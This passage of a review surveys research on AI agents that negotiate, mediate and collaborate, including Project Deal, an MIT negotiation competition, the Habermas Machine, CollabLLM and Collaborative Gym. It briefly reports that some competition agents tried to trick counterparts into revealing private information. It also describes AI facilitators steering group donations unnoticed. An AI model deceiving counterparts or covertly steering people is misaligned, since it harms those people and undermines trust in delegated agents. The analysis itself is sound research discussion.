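The warm agents' smaller gains could come from closing difficult deals that cold agents would lose, rather than from giving too much away. Suppose a cold agent reaches six deals in ten negotiations and earns 50 points from each, for a total of 300. A warm agent earns the same from those six and also closes three difficult ones for 35 points each. Its total is 405, but its average per deal falls to 45, so it would look softer even though it conceded nothing extra.

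The researchers also did not assign warmth and dominance at random, so people who wrote warm instructions may have written better instructions in general. The best all-round agent had instructions to analyse its role, priorities and counterpart in detail before starting, and to protect this analysis from the other side. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked near the top both for what it kept and for the impression it left. Some agents, including the one that kept the most value, tried to trick their counterparts into revealing private information. The agent that kept the most value also left one of the worst impressions in the competition.

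These impressions came from a questionnaire answered by other AI agents, which is an odd measure of satisfaction, so Vaccaro and colleagues also had 259 people negotiate with the agents. People's ratings correlated moderately with the AI agents' ratings, at 0.54, so agents that other models rate highly are likely to leave a better impression on people too. Warm agents might not get more points out of people, though, because people may exploit a friendly machine, as participants did with the cooperative agents in the experiment by Wang and colleagues.

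Anthropic found almost no effect of toughness and the MIT competition found several effects, but these results conflict less than they seem to. The MIT researchers had far more negotiations, so they could detect much smaller effects. Their entrants were also trying to win with carefully written instructions, while most of Anthropic's employees gave theirs as a passing remark in an interview. In Project Deal, the agents mostly haggled over prices, which left less room for the trade-offs that made warmth useful when negotiating a lease.

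Neither team compared models from different companies. Researchers at Yale University have now done so in 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026). In its December 5 announcement, Yale promised some of the clearest answers yet about which model comes out ahead and why, but did not name the models or the winner.

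### Loyalty to the principal, fairness to the counterpart

In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had been asking law firms how their lawyers negotiate. According to Colliander's account of the story, two people familiar with the company's thinking said Anthropic wanted to understand how lawyers press a client's case while respecting that the outcome should be reasonable. In *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, Loupia (2026) describes the question as how to defend a client without crushing the other side. Anthropic declined to comment.

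The argument for loyalty begins with the principal, who has handed over a decision and can't watch what happens. An agent that gives up $10 to be fair is giving away the principal's money. People already expect human agents to take their side. According to Colliander, Anthropic's book exchange report draws a comparison with American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price for their clients.

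An agent may also be a poor judge of what is fair. Suppose Celine would accept as little as $30 for her bicycle and Rowan would pay up to $80. Any price in between leaves both better off, and their gains always add up to $50.

| Price | Celine's gain | Rowan's gain |
|---|---|---|
| $38 | $8 | $42 |
| $55 | $25 | $25 |
| $65 | $35 | $15 |

With these invented limits, the price Opus got splits the gains more evenly than Haiku's, so a stronger agent for one side can make a deal fairer. But Celine's agent has no access to Rowan's $80 limit. If it aims for an even split, it has to rely on what Rowan's agent reveals, and Rowan's agent has a reason to give a lower figure.

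A loyal agent need not worry about this if the other side has an equally good agent working for its own principal, roughly as each side in court has its own lawyer. This argument depends on the two sides being evenly matched. As Project Deal shows, if both agents are loyal but one is weaker, the person with the weaker agent loses money to the person with the stronger one in deal after deal, possibly without either person noticing.

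Fairness can also be in the principal's interest. A person who bargains too hard may lose the deal, and the dominant agents in the MIT competition reduced the value that the two sides created together. Principals may also have to keep dealing with the other party afterwards, as a tenant does with a landlord. Mark cared more about his coworkers' goodwill than about a few dollars, so an agent that bargained too hard with them would have failed him even if it got good prices.

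Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "fairness" for demands that cost the principal very different amounts. An agent that refuses to lie about the bicycle's latch denies Celine only what she could have gained by deception. An agent that accepts $55 when it could have had $65 gives up $10 she was entitled to ask for. It seems reasonable to require honesty from every agent and leave generosity to the principal, who can choose it in the interview as Mark did. Someone also has to set a default for when the principal has expressed no view, and that default will affect far more deals than explicit instructions will. The book exchange suggests that a considerate default may leave people only slightly worse off, at least when the stakes are low.

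According to the Financial Times, one idea Anthropic has explored is a signed document in which the user confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Colliander compares this to a power of attorney. The counterpart could rely on it as evidence that the agent had authority to sell the bicycle. It would also settle in advance how generous the agent may be. However, few people read what they sign, and a document drafted by the agent's maker may mostly reflect the maker's preferences.

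### Who gets the better agent

Nothing suggests that Opus got its better prices mainly by lying, so honest agents would not have protected the people Haiku represented, and unequal representation needs another remedy.

Cheap agents could reduce inequality. Vaccaro told the Financial Times that powerful models could give negotiating skill to people who have never been able to afford a representative, but that gaps could grow if the best agents go mainly to those with the most resources. Large companies have a head start. Vaccaro and colleagues mention that in 2022 Walmart began using an automated system to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not have handled one by one. A small supplier whose owner negotiates without an agent is in a weaker position than a Project Deal employee represented by Haiku.

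Another approach is to change the market so that bargaining skill counts for less. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, warn that markets of AI agents could worsen inequality, and consider auctions as a way to allocate resources fairly. In one common kind of auction, every buyer submits a single secret bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Each buyer's best bid is then what the item is worth to them, whatever the others do, and there is no haggling in which Opus could outdo Haiku. This could have worked for the ruby, which several people wanted. It would help less with a broken bicycle with one interested buyer, or a job offer with many terms to settle. The agent would also still need an accurate estimate of what the item was worth to the person it represents.

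Brokers and financial advisers have to pass licensing exams. Anthropic's researchers suggest that agents may need a similar certificate, along with a test of whether an agent has understood its client. Such a test would address the errors in the book rankings. A certificate could guarantee a minimum standard of bargaining, but it would not make Haiku bargain as well as Opus.

Someone who does discover a bad deal also needs to know where to complain. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects that people will never see most dealings between agents. He also asks whether people harmed by an outcome that many agents produced together will be able to reach anyone with the authority to fix it. Anthropic wrote in April that the legal and policy frameworks for such agents "simply don't exist yet".

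### When an agent should check back

The agents in Project Deal never asked the people they represented anything after the interview. Anthropic says in a footnote that this does not reflect how it thinks agents should work in the real world. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic is still weighing how often agents should check back. Anthropic is also unsure how suspicious they should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid".

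If an agent asked about every offer, its principal might as well do the bargaining. MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table* includes roles in which the person does bargain, such as one where the AI coaches them. But someone who delegates the sale of a bicycle presumably wants to think about it less, and when the agent is buying, a seller who has to wait hours for an answer may lose interest.

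A simple rule is to ask when the expected cost of a mistake is greater than the cost of interrupting. If *q* is the probability that the principal would reject the deal, *L* is what the mistake would cost, and *c* is the cost of the interruption, the agent should ask when

q × L > c

If there is a 10% chance that someone does not want a $60 snowboard, and they could not resell it, the expected loss is $6, which is probably worth a short message. With the same chance of error, the expected loss on a $3 bag of ping-pong balls is 30 cents, which is too little to be worth an interruption. For a job offer or a lease, even a small chance of error would justify a question.

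This rule is weak because the agent has to estimate *q* itself. An agent that is wrong about nearly two in five pairs of books, but believes it is wrong about one in twenty, will stay silent when it should ask. Designers could instead set fixed limits, such as requiring approval for anything over $50 or anything the principal did not mention in the interview. They could also have the agent ask more questions at the start, when nobody is waiting for a reply.

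Checking back also works much better for some mistakes than for others. The man with two snowboards would have stopped the purchase at once, because he knew what he owned. Celine didn't know what her bicycle could sell for, so if Haiku had asked her to approve $38, she might well have said yes. To judge the offer, she would have needed to know that another agent could get $65, and Anthropic knew this only because it had run the same market four times. A commercial service could show users what other agents had recently got for similar goods, but neither of Anthropic's experiments tested whether that would help people recognise a poor deal.

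## The Habermas Machine: helping groups of people agree

The Habermas Machine, a mediator from Google DeepMind, reads what several people think about a political question and writes a statement they might all endorse. It doesn't trade or compete for points, and it doesn't work for just one person, as each agent in Project Deal did. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) found that people preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and that groups were less divided after using it.

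The Habermas Machine is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who proposed that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree. A mediator never chooses whether to cooperate or defect, so researchers have to ask instead whether the participants agree more afterwards and whether the mediator treated them fairly.

### From opinions to a group statement

The machine uses a method called caucus mediation, in which a mediator meets each person privately and then proposes something they might all accept. The participants never talk to each other. In the experiments, groups of up to five people spent about 15 minutes on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

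1. Each person wrote an opinion in private, usually with reasons.
2. A language model drafted 16 possible group statements.
3. A second, smaller model read each person's opinion and predicted how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings and picked a winner.
5. The system repeated steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners. The participants ranked these themselves, and the same rule picked one.
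6. Each person criticised that statement in private. The system used the criticisms to write new statements, and the group ranked them again.

Both models were versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind language model, further trained on ratings and rankings from earlier participants. The researchers tested the system with parts removed and found that the predicted vote contributed most to people's approval.

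### A vote among three drafts

Suppose Asha wants to lower the voting age, Ben wants to keep it at 18, and Carla would like to try a lower age in local elections. The first model writes three drafts:

- **A:** lower the voting age to 16 for all elections
- **B:** keep it at 18 and teach more about politics in schools
- **C:** lower it to 16 for local elections, then review the results

The second model predicts these rankings:

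| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | A | C | B |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Carla | C | A | B |

Each draft is one person's first choice, so counting only first choices would produce a tie. The machine instead uses the Schulze method, which compares the drafts in pairs. Ben and Carla prefer C to A, so C wins that comparison 2–1. Asha and Carla prefer C to B, so C wins again. C is therefore the overall winner, because the Schulze method always selects a draft that beats every other draft.

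Sometimes no draft beats all the others, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The Schulze method then compares chains of wins and judges each chain by its narrowest win. With three drafts, this means ignoring the narrowest of the three wins. The method also stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which matters when one model has written all 16.

A wrong prediction can change which draft wins. For example, if the second model wrongly predicts that Carla prefers A to C, then A beats both other drafts and wins. Carla can still rank A low or criticise it, but she may never see C.

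### The machine against human mediators

The research involved 5,734 people in the UK, most of them recruited online. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group to mediate. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for statements that the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. They also agreed with the machine's statements more strongly, even after the researchers adjusted for the fact that those statements were longer.

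This is a modest win over amateur mediators. Professionals might have done better, and the amateurs did not get to revise their statements after hearing criticism.

Another 155 people, who had not been in the groups, rated the statements. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative, less illogical, and better at capturing the majority's view. The paper's summary also mentions higher ratings for fairness, but the detailed results support this only in part. The raters thought the machine's statements were less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion, but their ratings did not differ significantly on how fairly the statements summarised the group's opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

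People's criticisms improved the machine's statements. In the three main sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the first one 64–68% of the time. This might have been only because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which the machine received the criticisms for only some of the revised statements. People ranked those statements higher than the ones written without the criticisms.

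### Whether groups became less divided

Before and after each session, people rated their agreement with positions such as "Taxes are too high". The researchers measured a group's agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side. A group of five that splits 3–2 scores 20 points, and one that splits 4–1 scores 60.

The average score rose by about 8 points, as it would if every group began with a 3–2 split and one person joined the majority in one of every five groups. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%.

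In 75 other groups, members read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement did not change. But these people did not hold a conversation, so the experiment does not show that the machine reduces division more than an ordinary discussion would. The AI may not be essential, since people's views converged similarly when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's.

People moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The majority grew in 29–32% of the rounds that began with disagreement, and the minority grew in 20–26%. To test whether the statements themselves favored the majority, Tessler and colleagues used software to place every opinion and statement on a scale from disagreement to agreement. They then estimated what mix of majority and minority opinions best matched each statement's position.

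Minorities made up 29% of group members on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. If the majority's opinions averaged 10 on the line and the minority's averaged 0, the first statement would be at 7.1 and the revised one at 6.4. The minority probably gained because it had more to criticise. These positions are approximate, because people's positions on the line correlated at only 0.64 with their own ratings of how much they agreed.

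### The citizens' assembly

A citizens' assembly brings together a representative group of the public to discuss an issue. To test the machine in such a setting, the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that helps run these assemblies, recruited 200 people who matched the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They took part in three weekly one-hour online sessions and considered nine questions without the expert testimony that assemblies usually hear.

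Agreement within groups rose as it had before. Opinion across the groups also moved in a consistent direction on five questions:

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net-zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

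The evidence for the last three shifts is weaker, and views on Brexit did not change. The assembly had no comparison group, so people may have changed their minds partly because they spent longer thinking about the questions.

### Agreeing on a text

Endorsing a statement does not commit anyone to anything. Two people could both approve of "protecting the countryside while building the homes we need" and then disagree about whether to build on a particular field. No public decision depended on the statements in these experiments, so people risked little by approving one.

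Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground can be a set of shared points that informs later proposals, and need not be a decision. They also say people may endorse a statement because they think the process was fair. In a follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues add that a mediator could list the group's remaining disagreements as an agenda for a vote or a negotiation. They concede that a policy people support in principle may fail in practice if they do not trust each other. This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the machine a first step towards cooperation, and the experiments did not test the later steps.

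Some critics question the machine's goal of helping people agree. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the scholar Volpe argues that Habermas never thought discussion should aim at consensus. On this view, a machine that maximises approval may get in the way of people reasoning freely together.

### Helping people talk to each other

Another objection is that the participants never meet. CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, a commentary on the experiment, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships involved in democratic discussion. In the follow-up, Tessler and colleagues accept that private mediation may do little to build trust and empathy, but note that people may be more honest in private and that a digital process can include many who would never be included in a face-to-face meeting. Participants also usually felt that they had influenced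 the outcome.

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) recommends a different kind of mediator, one that supports people's own exchanges and leaves the conclusions to them. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, an assistant that suggested messages to people during divisive political conversations online. The other person in the conversation rated the conversation's quality higher, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views. Neither changed their position on the policy, so a conversation can improve without bringing people closer to agreement.

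AI can also help before a discussion starts. Revel (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, studied 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups. Groups whose members had first thought through the issue with a chatbot scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on an established index of discussion quality. The benefit was largest in groups that disagreed.

The results are more mixed when an AI joins the discussion. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had 138 groups of three choose the best of three job candidates. Each member knew some facts that the others did not, and the group needed to combine them to identify the best one. The AI, which did not know the answer, summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and challenged early agreement. With the AI, 57% of groups agreed on the best candidate, compared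 with 33% without it.

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports a larger experiment at Microsoft Research, which used the same kind of task with 1,475 people. An AI facilitator got them to share more information, but neither the AI nor a human facilitator significantly changed their final decisions. Córdova and colleagues' task may have been easier, because their participants did not all start out favoring the same wrong candidate. Their AI also argued against hasty agreement.

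*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), a study by DeepMind researchers, tested live LLM facilitators in groups of three that divided real money among charities. The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but groups already agreed closely without help, which left little room for improvement. People still preferred having a facilitator, often because they felt it included everyone, although participation was no more equal than without one.

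AI mediation can also fail when group members differ in power. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment on 24 Korean groups, each with three senior members and one junior. The final decision matched the seniors' preference 80% of the time, with or without AI. When an AI passed on the junior's messages, the junior took part more but felt less safe speaking up. Having the AI post its own counterarguments worked better and left juniors more satisfied, even though they still lost.

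These experiments used different mediators and tasks, so they neither confirm nor refute the 8-point rise in agreement. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) came closer to the original design by testing a version of the Habermas Machine built on Gemma 2 9B, the model used in the Concordia contest. It found that another method of choosing among drafts scored better, and that giving the machine more drafts did not clearly help. However, the scores came from language models rather than from people affected by the statements.

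### Who controls the mediator

Whoever runs a mediator can influence the outcome without writing any of the statements, because they choose the question, the model that drafts the statements, the data used to train the predictions and the voting rule. In the voting-age example, an operator who wanted A to win could leave out C. The three participants would then see A beat B 2–1 in a real vote with an accurate count.

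To check for accidental bias, Tessler and colleagues tested whether people in the citizens' assembly moved towards a position more often when the machine's statements leaned that way. They found no significant link, but the estimate was in the direction of influence, and the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a moderate one. The test also could not show what a dishonest operator could do.

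The follow-up proposes showing people the predicted rankings and letting them correct mistakes. Carla could then say that she prefers C. This would help guard against bad predictions, but it would not reveal a draft that the operator had removed. The follow-up also presents the voting rule as a visible way to decide how much weight minorities get. Researchers tried several options in an earlier version of the system, from weighing everyone equally to considering only the person who disagreed most. Somebody has to choose among these, and the follow-up leaves open who should train and run the system.

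The charity experiment shows that AI facilitators can steer a group even when their operator is honest. Groups with one type of AI facilitator gave 5.5 percentage points less to the Global Fund for Women than groups with no facilitator, and groups with another type gave 3.8 points less. Parisi and colleagues think the facilitators made unusual proposals more prominent by repeating them in summaries. The researchers had not set out to test for steering, so other experiments should check the result. But the steering affected real donations, and a check of agreement alone would have missed it because overall agreement barely changed. People also reported more trust in the process in the conditions where the facilitators had influenced the result.

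The Habermas Machine assumes that participants write what they really think, so someone might be able to steer the statement towards their opinion by exaggerating it. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call for tests in which people deliberately try to manipulate the system.

Some people may not want to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reviews a study in which people were less willing to join a discussion when AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If those people stay away, even an unbiased mediator will produce a statement that leaves out their views.

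### Whether approval rewards vague wording

A system trained to win approval might learn to write statements so vague that nobody can object. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested this with the Habermas Machine's own statements. They asked simulated people whether each statement would permit or rule out particular actions. If *x* is the average answer, with "permits" counting as 1 and "rules out" as 0, the ambiguity of a statement in one case is

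4x(1 − x)

This is 0 when everyone gives the same clear answer and 1 when they are evenly split. A statement's overall score is the average across all cases.

The more ambiguous statements received fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more "slightly agree" or neutral ones, while the proportion of people who disagreed hardly changed. Vagueness therefore seems to have reduced strong support without winning over opponents, which is good evidence against the simplest form of the objection. But in a separate test, the simulated people's judgements matched those of real people only moderately, with a correlation of 0.48. Dong and colleagues also compared the machine's statements only with each other, so all of them could still be vaguer than a good human mediator's.

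The problem may get worse in large groups. Tessler and colleagues warn that maximising approval among thousands of people could produce short, bland statements. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results in stages. People could inspect the statement at every stage, but a view held by one person at each table might disappear at the first stage. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested AI summaries of 1,000 opinions on two questions, and every model represented people who considered themselves in the minority less well than the rest.

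A public website called Habermolt now applies the same voting rule to discussions between AI agents. Each agent interviews its user, then writes opinions, proposes group statements and ranks the proposals on the user's behalf (Low, Duys and colleagues, *Habermolt*, 2026). By May 2026, the site had hosted 140 discussions with 159 agents.

The researchers compared ten ways of producing a group statement. Habermolt's own method represented users' opinions best, but two AI judges rated its statements only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easy they were to act on. A single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9 but represented users less well. A statement that specifies who must do what, and by when, gives people more to disagree with.

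In the Habermas Machine experiments, people wrote their own opinions and ranked the statements themselves. On Habermolt, agents can do both while their users are away, so a statement can win even if hardly any of the people it is meant to represent have read it. Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site had ever revised an opinion submitted in their name.

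## CollabLLM: training a model to work with a person

When someone asks a language model to help write a report, the person and the model usually work toward the same goal. Cooperation can still fail because the person has not said exactly what they want, or has not decided yet. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to find out by asking. People who wrote documents with it were more satisfied and finished about a tenth faster than people who used the same model without the training.

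### Why models guess instead of asking

Companies usually turn a raw language model into an assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare replies to the same message, a second model learns to predict which replies they prefer, and the assistant learns to write replies that this second model scores highly. Each score normally covers a single reply.

Suppose Dana asks an assistant for a summary of her team's spring sales. The assistant could reply with a tidy two-page summary, or it could ask who will read it and how long it should be. A rater who sees only these two replies will probably prefer the summary, since the question gives Dana nothing she can use. The rater can't see that Dana's boss wants half a page, or that Dana will spend the next ten minutes asking for changes. After training on many such comparisons, the assistant learns to guess what people want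 instead of asking them.

Wu and colleagues describe a similar problem with longer texts. A model may write an introduction and then a conclusion that score well separately but don't fit together in one article.

### Scoring a reply by what comes after it

Their solution is to score each reply by how the whole conversation is likely to turn out:

MR(mⱼ) = E[ R(t₁…ⱼ , f | g) ]

MR stands for "multiturn-aware reward". Here mⱼ is the model's reply at turn *j*, t₁…ⱼ is the conversation up to and including that reply, *f* is one way the conversation might continue, and *g* is what the user wants. E means the average over possible continuations. The reward for a complete conversation *t* is

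R(t | g) = S(result, target) − min[λ × tokens, 1] + J(t)

S measures how closely the final result matches what the user wanted. The middle term is a penalty for the amount the user has to read and write, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). λ sets the size of the penalty, and the penalty can't exceed 1. J is a score from 0 to 1 that another language model gives for qualities such as how engaging the conversation was.

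GPT-4o-mini simulates the user in the continuations. It has a hidden goal, such as getting the assistant to reproduce a finished article, and is instructed to start with vague requests, make little effort and occasionally get things wrong. For each reply, Wu and colleagues simulated three continuations of up to two more turns and averaged the results.

Dana's summary shows how this changes the ranking. If the model writes at once, she has to correct the length, then the dates, then the layout, and gets the summary she wants on the fourth turn. If the model first asks about all three, she gets it on the second turn.

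Suppose each draft has 400 tokens and the other messages total 100. The first draft scores 0.4 for matching what Dana wants, and the final version scores 0.8 in both cases. J is always 0.5, and λ is 0.0001, the value Wu and colleagues used for documents.

| Model's first reply | Score for that reply alone | Score for the whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a draft | 0.4 − 0.04 + 0.5 = 0.86 | 0.8 − 0.17 + 0.5 = 1.13 |
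| Asks a question | 0 − 0.00 + 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.8 − 0.05 + 0.5 = 1.25 |

Guessing wins if only the first reply counts, and asking wins if the whole conversation does.

Asking a question wastes a turn if the first draft would have been right. With these numbers, asking saves turns on average only if the guess would be wrong more than a third of the time. The reward can teach a model when to ask, but the penalty for needless questions is small. An unnecessary exchange of 80 tokens lowers the reward by 0.008 with the setting for documents and by 0.04 with the one for code and mathematics. J can easily vary by more than that, and under the published instructions for judging interactivity, only an assistant that "asks all relevant questions" can get the top mark.

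In one of the paper's examples, a simulated user wants a short program that splits a text file into words. The untrained model writes the program immediately, but also makes it convert everything to lowercase and delete common words, which the user didn't request. The user objects, and the final version still fails its tests. The trained model first asks how the user wants to split the text and handle errors, and its program passes every test. A language model that rated only the helpfulness of each model's first reply gave the immediate program a higher score, while the multiturn-aware reward was much higher for the questions.

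### Results with simulated users

Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. They compared the trained model with the original, and with the original given detailed instructions to ask clarifying questions. The table shows the trained version that the paper's headline figures are based on.

| Task and measure | Untrained | Instructed to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
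| Documents: similarity to the target article (0–100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code: programs that passed their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity, averaged over the three tasks (0–100) | 37 | 47 | 68 |

The paper reports an average relative improvement of 18.5% in task performance over the instructed model. The absolute gains are between 2 and 4 points. In mathematics, for example, the trained model solved 33 of 200 problems and the instructed model solved 25. Interactivity improved much more, but training rewarded it directly, so this mostly confirms that the training worked. Conversations also became 8–18% shorter, so the extra questions did not give users more to read.

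On the document task, Wu and colleagues also trained models to maximise the score of the immediate reply. These models did worse than those trained on simulated continuations, even when the immediate score included the same measures of quality, length and engagement. The improvement therefore came at least partly from taking later turns into account.

Training only on code also made the model ask for clarification more often on a different task, answering questions about short texts. It asked about 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the untrained model and 15% for the much larger GPT-4o. But it also asked about 28% of the clear questions, compared with 10% for the untrained model and 4% for GPT-4o. The light penalty for unnecessary questions may partly explain why it asked when it didn't need to.

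### Results with people

In the study with human users, 201 people recruited online each wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. Each person worked with one of the three assistants for at least eight turns and didn't know which assistant it was.

People who used CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the untrained model, and 57% of them rated their document as very good, compared with 39% for the untrained model. They also spent 10.4% less time than users of the untrained model and 15.6% less than users of a model that was only instructed to ask questions. These figures imply that the instruction alone made people about 6% slower than they were with the untrained model. One user of the instructed model complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over".

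The study leaves some doubt about the benefits. Only the people who wrote the documents rated them, so it is unclear whether other readers would have found them better. Everyone also had to complete eight turns, so the study could not show whether good questions let people finish in fewer, as in Dana's case.

The simulated users in training also had a finished article or a correct answer to aim for, while a real writer may discover what they want as they write. One participant praised CollabLLM for "making you think of things you never thought of". Only the engagement score could have rewarded this, because the score for the result measured how closely it matched a fixed target.

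By 2026, companies were advertising similar behavior in their main products. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra uses context to fill routine gaps and asks focused questions "when the answer could change the outcome". But the problem has not disappeared. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review of the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's judgement, though the review also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the company has more work to do to make its models nice to work with.

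### Working at the same time

CollabLLM and its user take turns, as in any chat, but colleagues who share a document don't wait for each other. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) is a system in which a person and an agent can both act at any time. They share a workspace, such as a text editor or a data notebook, and either can change it or send a message. The software notifies the agent whenever the person does something, and the agent decides whether to act, write to the person or wait.

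In the main study, 99 people worked with an agent based on GPT-4o in 150 sessions. They planned trips, analysed data or wrote the related-work section of a research paper. They then compared the results with what a fully autonomous agent had produced from the same initial request.

| Task | Users preferred the joint result | Satisfaction with the collaboration (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 86% | 3.78 |
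| Data analysis | 74% | 4.06 |
| Related work | 66% | 3.06 |

The autonomous agent had only the initial request, so much of this advantage probably comes from details people added later, such as which cities they wanted to visit. Collaboration is meant to bring in such details, but the advantage doesn't show that the agent was good at drawing them out. Users were least satisfied with the related-work section, where they often had expert knowledge and firm opinions about how to organise the papers, and had to direct the agent step by step.

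Results with simulated users show how much the agent relied on human patience. The next table compares autonomous agents with the best collaborative design in travel planning, where agents had 30 steps to finish. Shao and colleagues scored only finished plans, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column recalculates the average, counting unfinished plans as zero.

| Model | Plans finished, alone → with user | Quality of finished plans | Quality with unfinished plans as zero |
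|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3% → 73.5% | 0.59 → 0.67 | 0.52 → 0.49 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98.0% → 85.3% | 0.62 → 0.70 | 0.60 → 0.60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% → 94.1% | 0.58 → 0.68 | 0.57 → 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.5% → 70.6% | 0.65 → 0.71 | 0.48 → 0.50 |

Collaboration improved the finished plans for every model, but when failures are included, only Claude clearly benefited. Human users, however, completed every session because they persisted until the work was done.

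Shao and colleagues found communication failures in 65% of the sessions with people: agents worked without saying what they were doing, did not report when they had finished, or summarised their work badly. In 40% of sessions, agents lost track of the situation, for instance by ignoring earlier messages or repeating a question. One agent kept hitting the same error in its code and neither asked for help nor used the person's suggestion.

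Letting both sides act freely seemed to help. In a smaller comparison, 20 professionals per task tried the same agent with and without enforced turns. In both travel planning and data analysis, 70% preferred the version without enforced turns, and they were more satisfied with it, though the quality of the results hardly differed. One participant wanted the agent to keep working while it asked for help with an error. OpenAI now says GPT-6 Astra does this in its coding tool, Codex, where it can ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, but waits for a reply before making consequential decisions.

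### An AI or a person as a teammate

Collaborative Gym compares an agent working with a person to an agent working alone. Someone deciding how to staff a project may find it more useful to compare an AI teammate with a human one. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) made this comparison by randomly assigning 2,234 people to work with either another participant or an agent based on GPT-4o. Participants created advertisements for a think tank's annual report.

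Each team had 40 minutes to make as many good ads as it could, using a chat window and a shared workspace for text and images. Every ten seconds, the software prompted the agent to choose whether to act. The agent could write messages, edit text, and choose or generate images, just as a person could, but only people could submit ads. Nobody told participants what kind of partner they had until the end.

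| Measure | People with an AI, compared with people in human pairs |
|---|---|
| Ads per person | 50% more |
| Messages sent per person | 56% more |
| Direct edits to the text | 73% fewer |
| Share of text work done by the partner | 58%, compared with 50% |
| Text quality (1–7) | 0.32 higher |
| Image quality (1–7) | 0.14 lower |

The productivity figure counts ads per *person*. The paper's figures imply that a human pair still produced more in total, roughly eight ads compared with six for a person with an AI. The agent was therefore worth less than a second person, though it also cost less. No one in the experiment worked alone, so the results can't show whether the agent increased output, or by how much.

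When people worked with an AI rather than another person, a larger share of their messages gave instructions or dealt with the plan, and a smaller share built rapport or expressed feelings. One person asked the AI for a picture of a professional at a desk, whereas members of human pairs apologised for fetching coffee and debated whether blue or green would look better. Social talk may be useful between people, since those in human pairs who did more of it also produced more ads. In teams with an AI, people who did more of it produced fewer and worse ads. But people chose how to talk, so these links don't show that changing someone's style would change their results.

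Almost everyone with an AI partner (94.5%) recognised it as one. In many of the economic games, recognising a machine made people less cooperative. In this study, people had nothing to gain by cheating their partner, and those who recognised the AI sent it more messages and focused them more on the task.

Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where users saw them 4.9 million times. Ads from the two kinds of team did about equally well. Better text attracted more clicks, but the AI's advantage in text increased clicks by only about 1%, on a click rate of 0.14%. Ads made with the AI also had more similar text, which could matter to a company that wants variety.

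The experiment took place in October 2024, and language models and image generators have improved a great deal since, so the weakness in images may well be gone. The shift from editing to delegating is more likely to last, since better agents give people even less reason to do the work themselves. Delegating also makes people more dependent on what the agent tells them.

### Agreeing to please

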